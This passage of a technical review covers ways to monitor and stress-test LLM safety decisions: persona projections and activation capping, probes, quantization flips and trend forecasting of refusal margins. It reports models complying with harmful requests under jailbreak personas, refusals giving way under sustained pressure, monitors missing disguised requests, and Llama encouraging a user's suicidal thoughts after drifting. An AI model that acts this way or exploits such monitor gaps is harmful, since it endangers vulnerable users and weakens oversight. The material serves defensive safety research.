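Any two groups of responses have a difference of means, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the axis is important to the model. Lu and colleagues therefore also applied principal component analysis, which uses no label for the assistant and finds the directions along which the role vectors vary most. The first component ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay near one end of this component but well inside the range on the next nine. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the first component and the axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

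Still, one axis misses much of the variation in activations. In ordinary chat responses, all the role components together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of it. Much of the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

Lu and colleagues tested for a causal link using 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful question. These prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering toward the assistant end reduced the rate substantially, and steering away increased it slightly. Refusals rose only a little in some models, and most of the improvement came from harmless answers that redirected the user, so a refusal margin might not reflect much of this change.

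They also tried an intervention called activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a floor τ:

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

where v is the unit direction of the axis. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula raises the projection to τ. With the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, and with capping at several adjacent layers, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% without a loss on tests of general ability.

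### How conversations move the projection

Lu and colleagues then measured the projection during conversations in which nobody tried to jailbreak the model. Three other language models played the users. In each of four domains, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns and averaged the model's activations at each turn.

In conversations about coding and writing, the projection stayed within the normal assistant range. It fell much further when users discussed emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or questioned the model about its nature and self-awareness. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

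The projection of each response depended mostly on the user message just before it, although the fall looks like a gradual trend. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and used them to predict the projection of the next response. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only about 10% of the variation in its change from the previous response. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the projection high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its experience lowered it.

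The projection can therefore recover when the subject changes. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and its projection dropped. The user later asked for practical explanations, and the projection returned to the assistant range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, after consistently complying with earlier ones. A steady decline over ten turns may only mean that the user's messages became increasingly personal, and extrapolating the decline to turn 20 assumes that this trend will continue.

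### Projection and later harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection, which is not itself harmful, predicts a harmful reply on the next turn. They paired each of the 275 roles with each of 10 unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, and measured the projection of each response. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions and recorded how often the model replied harmfully.

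Openings with lower first-turn projections led to harmful replies more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). The projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings (the squares of those coefficients). Openings at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, while openings far from it varied widely, so a high projection was better evidence of safety than a low one was of danger. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

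The test gives a warning one turn ahead, but it compares different role prompts rather than following one conversation as it drifts. The role instruction may also have caused both the low projection and the harmful reply. Lu and colleagues show harm after gradual drift only in individual conversations. In one, Llama's projection declined slowly as a simulated user became attached to it, and Llama eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When they replayed the same messages with capping, Llama suggested contact with other people and identified signs of serious distress. None of the three models reasoned before answering, so the results may not apply to models that do.

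### Position matters more than movement between layers

The Assistant Axis experiments mostly read one middle layer. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, examined what the other layers add when the task is to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. They tested nine models on seven safety benchmarks and took the activation at the last prompt token of every layer. At each layer they computed three distances, all positive on the safe side:

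| Distance | Formula |
|---|---|
| To the class means | ‖h − μ(unsafe)‖ − ‖h − μ(safe)‖ |
| To the nearest neighbors | mean distance to 8 unsafe examples − mean distance to 8 safe examples |
| To a fitted boundary | w · z + b, where z is the activation after standardization |

This gives three paths through the layers for each prompt. Sim and Park summarized the paths with 39 numbers in three groups, position, movement and shape, and fitted a classifier to each group. Position includes the distance at the final layer and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Movement is the total amount by which the path moves toward the unsafe side from one layer to the next. Shape includes where the path first crosses the boundary and how much it wavers.

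| Summaries used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, three hard benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.954 | 0.821 |
| Movement | 0.900 | 0.781 |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.690 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 |

Movement is informative by itself, but it adds almost nothing once the classifier has the position features, which include the net change between the first and last layers. With false alarms limited to 5%, adding movement to position slightly raised the share of unsafe prompts caught on the hard benchmarks, from 29.8% to 30.4%. Reading many layers helped more. At the same false-alarm rate on familiar benchmarks, a classifier using the best single layer caught 68.6% of unsafe prompts, and one using the full set of summaries caught 75.0%.

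These results concern movement through the layers during one run of the model. A change in position between two versions of a model, or between two turns of a conversation, may still be informative.

The choice of distance also mattered when the prompts changed. On the training benchmarks, the fitted boundary separated the groups much more sharply than the class means did, but it kept only 31% of that separation on the hard benchmarks, while the distance to the class means kept 95% of its own. On the hard benchmarks, the class means alone reached an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the fitted boundary (0.825) or all three distances combined. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also improved transfer by restricting a probe's inputs. They projected activations onto a few persona directions before fitting probes for deception and sycophancy,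 and these probes generalized better across ten datasets than probes on raw activations. For monitoring over months, a simple direction may be a safer choice than the probe with the highest initial accuracy, but both studies changed the prompts, not the model, so neither tested for staleness.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Sim and Park's labels describe the prompt, so their distance estimates whether the prompt is unsafe, and the model may still answer an unsafe prompt. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured this gap in three models across 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in six that are less common there, such as Swahili and Khmer. They rarely refused harmless prompts in either group.

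Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from ten common languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the direction is causally linked to refusal. It also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rarer languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts.

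AUROC measures only the order of the scores, and in the rarer languages the scores of harmful prompts had also shifted downward, so many failures could reflect a weaker signal rather than a broken link between the signal and refusal. To test this, Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language. Whenever it labeled a prompt harmful, they added the harmfulness direction. Refusals of harmful prompts rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

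The harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse divide into two groups.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier detected the harm and the direction was added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |

In most of Qwen's remaining failures, the prompt was already on the harmful side of the classifier's boundary and the intervention pushed it further, but the model still did not refuse. Nearly all of Gemma's failures were cases the classifier missed.

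Other work suggests why the two can separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that judgment. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. In a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the harm signal peaked in the middle layers, and the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to it at every layer. When the experimenters added the harm direction at layer 10, it faded before reaching the output, so the strength of the link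 between the harm signal and refusal seems to vary between models.

A model's activations can therefore stay far from the harm boundary even when its decision has flipped. Suppose an update leaves the harm signal intact but weakens the later computation that turns it into a refusal. The distance to the harm boundary would stay the same while the refusal margin fell below zero. A tester who wants to track the decision should build the direction from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, so that the two sets differ in the model's decision rather than in whether the prompts are harmful.

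The distance can also look alarming when the model is behaving normally. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two independent English versions had a similarity of 0.969. When they used the English axis and the English capping threshold, the model's default state fell below the threshold in all 30 other languages. An alarm at that level would go off whenever a user switched from English. Each language needs its own baseline for normal behavior. Measuring one takes fairly little data, since Yoo and colleagues needed only 30 roles and 50 questions to reproduce the published English axis with a similarity of 0.964.

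### When activations add to the output margin

At the last position before the reply, the final layer's activation determines the logits. If u₁ and u₂ are the output weights for a refusing token and a complying token, then in the standard design

z₁ − z₂ = (u₁ − u₂) · norm(h)

where norm is the model's final rescaling of the activation. The first-token gap is thus already a projection of the final activation. A probe there that learns the same direction repeats the output margin, though one that learns another direction may pick up decisions that show only later in the answer.

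Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested how far internal readings go beyond the model's behavior. They compared 38 readouts on 15 models at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. To find out whether a readout followed the model's own decision or only the content of the prompt, they used prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let π₁ be the AUROC with which the first model's score identifies its own refusals among these prompts, and π₂ the same for the second model. The statistic is

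Π = π₁ + π₂ − 1

If both models' scores depended only on the prompt, they would rank the prompts identically. One model's score would then be wrong wherever the other's was right, and Π would be zero. For Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. For the first-token probability of refusing, Π was 0.45. Latent Guard's reading at the end of the instruction therefore mostly reflected the request, while its reading just before the reply followed the decision.

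Mishra and colleagues then reworded harmful and harmless prompts to disguise which were which. They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, about 4.5% of them for the median model.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| First-token probability of refusing | 31% |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23% |
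| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

The reading just before the reply did best of these, but much of its gain came from the way Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched replies for standard refusal phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitized or unconventionally worded refusals. The activation contained a graded tendency to refuse that neither the phrase search nor the first token captured. Reading it also missed harmful requests that the model itself failed to refuse. Each of the three models they examined in detail answered between 366 and 568 harmful requests that were framed as legitimate and that passed both versions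 of Latent Guard as well as Llama Guard 3.

Activations are therefore most useful alongside output margins when refusals have no standard opening, or when the decision forms after the first token. Activations at the end of the instruction can add separate information about the request, but so can a classifier that sees only the text. Activations kept an advantage only on persuasively framed prompts. With 2,000 training examples per class, a probe at that position ranked these prompts better than the text classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 in AUROC.

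A persona projection may also be useful because an operator can measure it during a harmless conversation, before any request arrives for which a refusal margin could be computed. Lu and colleagues did not compare it with inserting a harmful test request into a copy of the conversation and measuring the refusal margin there. The text of the user's last message predicts more than half of the variation in the projection, so an operator should also check whether a classifier on that text would give the same warning.

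## Perturbing the model to see how easily a decision flips

The readings described so far come from an undisturbed model. A perturbation test disturbs the model and counts how often its decision flips. This can reveal a fragile decision even when the tester doesn't know which tokens or directions the decision depends on. But a decision that survives one kind of disturbance may flip under another, so the test is useful only to the extent that its disturbances resemble what happens after deployment.

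### Choosing a disturbance and raising its strength

Each kind of expected drift suggests a disturbance that imitates it, and the tester can raise the strength of each disturbance.

| Expected change | Disturbance | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Users phrase requests differently | Reworded or misspelled prompts | Share of words edited |
| Retrieved documents or saved notes pile up | Irrelevant text beside the request | Length, and how relevant the prompt makes the text seem |
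| Conversations run longer | Further turns after the first decision | Number of turns |
| The operator compresses the model | Quantization | Number of bits removed |
| Training changes the model's internals | Noise added to activations or weights | Size of the noise relative to the original values |

The procedure is the same in every case:

1. Run the undisturbed model several times on a fixed set of prompts. Record each decision and, where possible, its margin.
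2. Apply the disturbance at its lowest strength, using several random draws (different typos, different passages or different noise).
3. Record the share of decisions that flip, raise the strength and repeat.
4. For each prompt, record the smallest strength that flips the decision. If nothing flips it, record that the threshold lies above the highest strength tested.

A stronger disturbance should include all the edits in the weaker one. Otherwise, a decision may flip only because the second set of edits happened to hit a more important word. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 4,200 French test questions this way. The light version of each question had missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos in 2.5% to 5% of its words. The heavy version kept those edits and added roughly as many more. On one math question, Qwen3-14B still gave the correct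 answer after the light edits but switched to a wrong one after the heavy edits.

Flips don't always accumulate as the perturbation gets stronger, though. Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy under heavy typos than under light ones, so it must have answered some questions wrongly with light typos and correctly with heavy ones. A tester who stops at the first flip would miss these reversals.

### The additive-noise model

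A simple model connects the margin to the chance of a flip. Suppose the disturbance adds a random amount ε to a margin m, and that ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This σ is the noise scale. A positive margin flips if ε is below −m, and a negative margin flips if ε is above |m|. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both cases give

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

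where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The quantity |m| / σ is the normalized margin. (The absolute value is needed only when the sign has a fixed meaning, as in refusing minus complying.)

| Margin (nats) | Flip probability, σ = 0.5 | Flip probability, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 5.5% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% |

Suppose 900 prompts have a margin of 2, 60 have a margin of 0.8 and 40 have a margin of 0.5. A normal distribution with σ = 0.5 predicts about ten flips, nearly all among the 100 prompts with small margins. Doubling σ roughly doubles the flip probability at a margin of 0.5 but multiplies it by about 700 at a margin of 2. Predictions for large margins are therefore very sensitive to errors in σ, and also to departures from the normal distribution.

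A tester can measure σ without observing any flips by running the original and disturbed versions on the same prompts, subtracting each original margin from the disturbed one, and taking the standard deviation of the differences. However, the standard deviation doesn't reflect a shift that all the margins share. If an update lowers every margin by exactly 0.4 nats, σ is zero, but every decision with a margin below 0.4 flips. A report should therefore give the mean change alongside σ.

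### Testing the model on quantization

Shewale and colleagues tested this formula on reward models. Their margin is the difference between the scores of two candidate responses, in the reward model's own units instead of nats. They compared 4-bit copies with the originals in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. In each combination, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred at a normalized margin below 2.

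How much this narrows the search depends on how many decisions lie in that range. In an 8-billion-parameter model quantized with NF4, only 7% of decisions were in that range, and they included every flip. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model quantized with a coarser method, the range held 64% of decisions and 95.6% of the flips, so it narrowed the search much less. Small models were more fragile because their noise was larger relative to the spread of their margins. In one model family under NF4, the ratio of σ to the standard deviation of the margins fell from 0.34 in the smallest model to 0.10 in the largest.

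The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations. For one model with a billion parameters, it predicted that 7.3% of decisions would flip, but 3.8% did. Such an overestimate is fairly harmless in a safety test.

For some judge models, which are general language models that read two responses and answer "A" or "B", the formula instead predicted too few flips. Shewale and colleagues measured a judge's margin as the difference between the logits of the two letters. The formula's predictions were too low in two of six combinations, and for a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip when 37.6% did. Some judges' decisions flipped at normalized margins of 3 to 5, where the formula gives probabilities between 0.1% and 0.00003%. A refusal margin is also a difference between a general language model's logits, so the judges are probably the closer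 comparison for refusals. A normalized margin of 4 is therefore not enough to show that a refusal is unlikely to flip.

Even so, margins were good at ranking decisions by how likely they were to flip, with an AUROC of 0.927 on the reward models' standard benchmark. Dividing by σ can't improve this ranking, because σ is the same for every margin within one model and one disturbance. The noise scale is useful for comparing models or disturbances, and for predicting the flip rate on new prompts. For prompts like those already tested, counting flips works better. With 200 calibration problems, the observed flip rate predicted the rate on the remaining problems to within about 1 percentage point on average, while the noise formula was off by 2.35 points. When Shewale and colleagues used one dataset to predict the flip rate on another, the noise formula was off by 0.59 points and the plain flip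 rate by 3.40, because the new prompts had different margins and only the formula takes margins into account.

Mistaken answers tend to flip more easily than correct ones. When Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers on a multiple-choice test changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect answers. The gap between the original model's top two options was also smaller when it was wrong. If the same applies to safety decisions, quantization could correct some mistaken refusals or compliance while introducing new errors.

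Using margins to predict flips assumes that the disturbance leaves the model mostly intact. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted image classifiers to 8-bit versions for phones and servers. On ResNet 50, where the conversions lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points, the original margin identified the flipped images with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97. On two smaller networks, the conversions lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 84 points, and the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. A conversion that changes most of a model's answers has to change confident ones too, so the original margins no longer show which decisions are at risk.

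Small margins still help detect when something has gone wrong. Rane chose the 200 images with the smallest margins before any conversion. All 40 versions that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set also flipped at least one of these images, and the 27 exact conversions flipped none. The low-margin images also gave a much stronger signal than a random sample. One 8-bit version of ResNet 50 flipped 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Rane tested image classifiers, but someone testing a language model could choose prompts the same way.

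### Flips that occur without a disturbance

Restarting a server or grouping requests differently can flip a few decisions, so a tester has to know how many flips these changes cause before attributing any to a disturbance. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted these flips among the same 2,400 decisions for two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list.

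| What changed | Flips, 9-billion-parameter model | Flips, 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The llama.cpp server handled one request at a time and gave identical results after a restart. The vLLM server handled up to 16 together, so its restarts also included differences in batching. For the noisiest 4-bit format, a restart alone flipped about a seventh as many decisions as quantization did. An 8-bit test is harder to interpret, because on the smaller model the mildest 8-bit format flipped 21 decisions and the worst restart flipped 20.

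A single repeat can give a misleading estimate of this noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit version of the larger model three times. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. They recommend repeating each quantized version more than once and reporting the largest difference. The number of flips relative to the original model barely changed between runs (137, 139 and 137), although not all the same decisions flipped. The flip rate is therefore more reliable than the smallest perturbation strength that flips the decision on a particular prompt, which needs more repeats to measure.

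Quantization can also introduce randomness. Some methods use a sample of data to choose how to round the numbers, so one quantized copy is a single random draw from the possible perturbations. Rane built two 8-bit versions of ResNet 50 from different samples. They disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images, nearly as often as one of them disagreed with the original (4.07%).

Where margins are available, the tester can subtract the background noise. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the change in margin between two undisturbed runs, and σ₁ the standard deviation between an undisturbed and a disturbed run. If the background noise and the disturbance are independent, the noise scale of the disturbance alone is

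σ = √(σ₁² − σ₀²)

With σ₁ at 0.5 and σ₀ at 0.3, this gives 0.4.

Stronger disturbances also flip more confident decisions. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the milder 8-bit format flipped no decision that the original model had given a probability above 0.663. The other 8-bit format flipped decisions with probabilities up to 0.867, and the two 4-bit formats up to 0.941 and 0.969. In every format, at least 86% of the flips still came from questions on which the original model's top probability was below 0.7, although these made up 16.3% of the full question set.

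### Edited and reworded prompts

Changes to the input affect many of the same decisions. Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered correctly and sorted them into four groups by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. They then measured how many answers turned wrong when the questions were edited to damage their spelling. In all six models, the group with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that turned wrong, and heavier edits raised that share. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points under the heavy edits, but the effect on the group with the smallest gaps was much larger. The edits left the sentences otherwise intact, so they are a mild test of rewording.

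Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used larger changes in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They took 500 multiple-choice questions and six published rewrites of each, which restructured sentences or added distracting material. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly but got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong. They define a question's margin as the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options. The margin on the original question predicted the failures on its rewrites with an AUROC of 0.869.

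They also tried to calculate where the boundary was. If δ is the change in an activation that the rewrite causes, and g is the gradient of the margin with respect to that activation, then a linear estimate of the new margin is

m′ ≈ m + g · δ

The model should fail when m′ falls below zero for any wrong option. At the middle layer, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.683 and almost never predicted a crossing. It did worse than the original margin alone, despite using more information, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and the later layers transform δ in ways the gradient doesn't capture. When Hu and colleagues combined the original margin with the size of δ and its growth between the middle and final layers, the AUROC rose to 0.907. But that method requires running the rewritten prompt, and the tester could read the answer directly from that run.

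### Irrelevant context

Extra text can shift all the margins in one direction, which breaks the assumption of zero-mean noise. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Their margin is log P(yes) − log P(no). The margin with the passage, m₁, followed the margin without it, m₀, along a nearly straight line:

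m₁ ≈ a · m₀ + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, the fitted line had a slope a of 0.55 and an intercept b of −1.05, and it explained 90% of the variation. On this line, a "yes" with a margin of 3 kept a margin of 0.6, but a "yes" with a margin of 1.5 fell to about −0.2 and became a "no". A "yes" therefore needed an original margin above −b / a, or 1.9 nats, to stay a "yes", where before any margin above zero was enough. Across the two models and four benchmarks for which Wang and colleagues list fitted values, this threshold ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 nats.

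They suggest that this happens because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens it reads. If the original tokens keep a share λ, and the passage alone would produce a margin of m₂, then the combined margin is roughly

m₁ ≈ λ · m₀ + (1 − λ) · m₂

so a = λ and b = (1 − λ) · m₂. For LLaVA, λ would be 0.55 and m₂ about −2.3, meaning that the unrelated passage by itself favors "no". This derivation assumes that attention to the original tokens stays about the same and that the later layers respond linearly.

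The flip rate also depended on how the prompt presented the passage. When the prompt included the passage without describing it, between 2.3% and 20.5% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. When the prompt introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image, Qwen2-VL-7B's flip rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 42.0%. The slope a fell under this framing, while b stayed about the same. A test that varied only the length of the added text would miss this effect.

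To include a shift in the noise model, the tester can plot the disturbed margins against the original ones, fit a line, and let s be the standard deviation of the points around it. For an original margin above zero, the flip probability becomes

P(flip) = Φ(−(a · m + b) / s)

With LLaVA's values and s at 0.5, a "yes" with a margin of 2 has a 46% chance of flipping. The model without the shift gives 0.003% for the same margin and amount of noise.

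The line also fitted reasonably well when the extra text was a dialogue history that didn't match the question, explaining 75% to 85% of the variation. Such a history is closer to the context a deployed assistant accumulates, but Wang and colleagues didn't test refusals. The extra terms helped less for quantization. Shewale and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to their reward models, and it improved predictions on held-out comparisons in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

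### Noise in the activations

Noise added to activations doesn't depend on a choice of words. The tester picks a random direction u of length 1 and replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + k · ‖h‖ · u

where k sets the strength. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one. In 5,000 dimensions, its component along a given direction is typically about 1/√5000, or 1.4% of its length. If a decision depends mostly on one direction, random noise has to be about 70 times as large as a push along that direction to move the activation equally far along it.

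Hu and colleagues took 27 cases in which rewriting a question had made Qwen3-32B's answer wrong, and changed the output of one attention component at the last token of the prompt. Moving that output toward its value for the original question restored the correct answer in 13 cases. Changes of the same size in random directions restored it in none of 108 attempts. The useful direction also depended on the question. In a follow-up that varied the order of the answer options, directions taken from the same question worked in 16 of 37 cases, those from other questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random ones worked in none of 148. Hu and colleagues chose this component after an earlier version had shown no clear benefit, but they fixed their method before testing it on new questions.

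A low flip rate under random noise may mean only that the noise missed a direction that would flip the decision. Steering along a known direction avoids this problem, but it tests only that direction.

### Stable regions and hidden boundaries

Raising the strength also matters because a model's output may barely respond to a disturbance until it reaches a boundary. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produced at their last token after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by

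A + α(B − A)

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the model's final activation had moved.

For unrelated prompts, the output hardly changed at first, jumped over a short range of α, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next tokens changed in a similar way. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. For pairs of similar prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both prompts lay in the same region.

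If safety decisions work this way, an output margin could give little warning. Suppose each update moves an activation a tenth of the way from a region where the model refuses to one where it complies, and the boundary is halfway. The refusal margin might barely change over the first four updates, then collapse at the fifth. Small perturbations would not flip the decision at first either. A projection could still show the activation's steady movement. A perturbation test strong enough to reach the boundary could show it too, because the strength needed to flip the decision would shrink with each update.

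It is uncertain how far this applies to refusals, because Janiak and colleagues used ordinary text, changed one token's activation and left the weights alone. The jump was smoother when they made the change after the seventh layer, and Gemma models didn't follow the general pattern. Margins also shifted measurably in the experiments with quantization and irrelevant context, so some disturbances have an effect despite the flat regions.

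### Refusals that give way later

A tester with only query access can continue a conversation after a refusal and record whether the model later complies. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way as agents in simulated workplaces. Another language model played a user who kept pressing for a prohibited action and adjusted to the agent's replies. Conversations averaged 14.7 turns. When the agent first refused, the share of conversations that still ended in the prohibited action varied widely.

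| Models | Initial refusals that later gave way |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Llama-3.3-70B | 5% to 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o | 12% to 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B | 34% to 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral Large 3 | 47% to 60% |

In Asif and colleagues' results, the 13 models rank almost identically by how often they refuse at first and by how well their refusals persist, although the researchers argue that persistence can't be inferred from the initial refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 81% of the time and 5% of its refusals gave way, while Mistral Large 3 refused 20% of the time and 60% gave way. One would expect this if models with small refusal margins both refuse less often and hold their refusals less firmly, but nobody measured margins in this experiment.

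They also ran each combination of scenario and pressure type up to ten times. GPT-4o took a prohibited action in 23% of the combinations on a single run, and in 51% at least once in ten runs. If every combination had the same 23% chance on each run, the second figure would be about 93%. Some combinations must therefore be much more fragile than others, as with individual prompts, so a tester should keep the results for each scenario separate.

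These rates come from deliberate pressure, so they don't estimate how often refusals fail in ordinary use. When the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies and adapt to them, the rate of prohibited actions fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### From one disturbance to slow drift

A large margin helps against both random disturbance and slow drift. Some decisions flip easily under several different disturbances. On ResNet 50, any two of Rane's 8-bit conversions flipped the same image at least 6.8 times as often as expected if their flips were independent. A perturbation test can therefore find decisions that deserve closer monitoring even if the disturbance doesn't exactly match the coming change.

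But drift can accumulate in one direction, while random changes partly cancel. Suppose each update shifts a margin by an average of μ and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. After n updates, the probability that a decision with an initial margin of m has flipped is

P = Φ(−(m + nμ) / (σ√n))

With a margin of 2 and a σ of 0.2, the normalized margin is 10, so a single update has almost no chance of flipping the decision. After 20 updates, the probability of a flip is only 1.3% if μ is zero, but 50% if μ is −0.1, which is half the noise scale. A single perturbation test would give nearly the same reassuring result in both cases.

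The direction of the shift is also hard to predict from another model. Shewale and colleagues gave two judge models pairs of math solutions in which the wrong one was written to be persuasive. The same 4-bit method made Qwen2.5-7B choose the wrong solution more often and Mistral-7B choose it less often. A tester could estimate μ better by fine-tuning copies of the deployed model on the kind of data that future updates will use and recording the mean change in margin for each group of prompts.

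None of these experiments followed the same decisions through a series of updates. A direct test would rank a model's decisions by the smallest disturbance that flips each one, fine-tune the model in small steps, and check whether the decisions flip in that order.

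## Forecasting the crossing point from a trend

A tester who measures the same decisions on every version of a model can use the trend to forecast when a decision will flip. The usual method is to fit a line to the margins measured so far, extend it to zero, and calculate the uncertainty in the crossing point. The forecast depends heavily on the scale used to measure the margins and on whether future changes resemble past ones.

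### From a series of margins to a predicted crossing

Suppose a refusal margin starts at 6 nats and falls by 1 with each update. The first four readings are 6, 5, 4 and 3, and a line through them reaches zero after six updates. The matching refusal probabilities are 99.8%, 99.3%, 98.2% and 95.3%, and a line fitted to them reaches 50% only after 34 updates. The margin is the better scale for forecasting because the probability barely changes while the margin is large.

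The forecast also depends on the horizontal scale. Updates differ in size, so training steps or training loss may give a straighter line than the number of updates. In most of the fine-tuning runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), misalignment increased along a logarithmic curve as the training loss fell. A tester can choose between scales by holding out the last few readings and checking which scale's trend line predicts them best. With a short series this test may be inconclusive, because two scales can fit equally well and still give very different crossing points.

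Suppose the readings from six successive versions, numbered 0 to 5, are 5.2, 4.3, 4.3, 3.9, 3.1 and 3.2 nats. The least-squares line is

m = 5 − 0.4t

where t is the version number, and it reaches zero at t = 12.5. For an interval, the tester calculates the 95% confidence band around the line and finds where the band includes zero, which here is from 9.4 to 20.4. The interval extends further on the late side because a slightly shallower slope delays the crossing more than an equally steeper slope brings it forward. If the readings were also compatible with a slope of zero, the interval would have no upper end.

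This calculation assumes that the scatter around the line is measurement error. If the scatter comes from real differences between updates, each difference carries over into every later version, and the tester should analyze the changes between readings instead. These changes are −0.9, 0, −0.4, −0.8 and +0.1. They still average −0.4, but the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.96 to +0.16, so the tester can no longer conclude from the same six readings that the margin is falling. Measuring one version repeatedly can help the tester tell which case applies. If those measurements vary much less than the readings vary around the line, most of the scatter comes from the updates.

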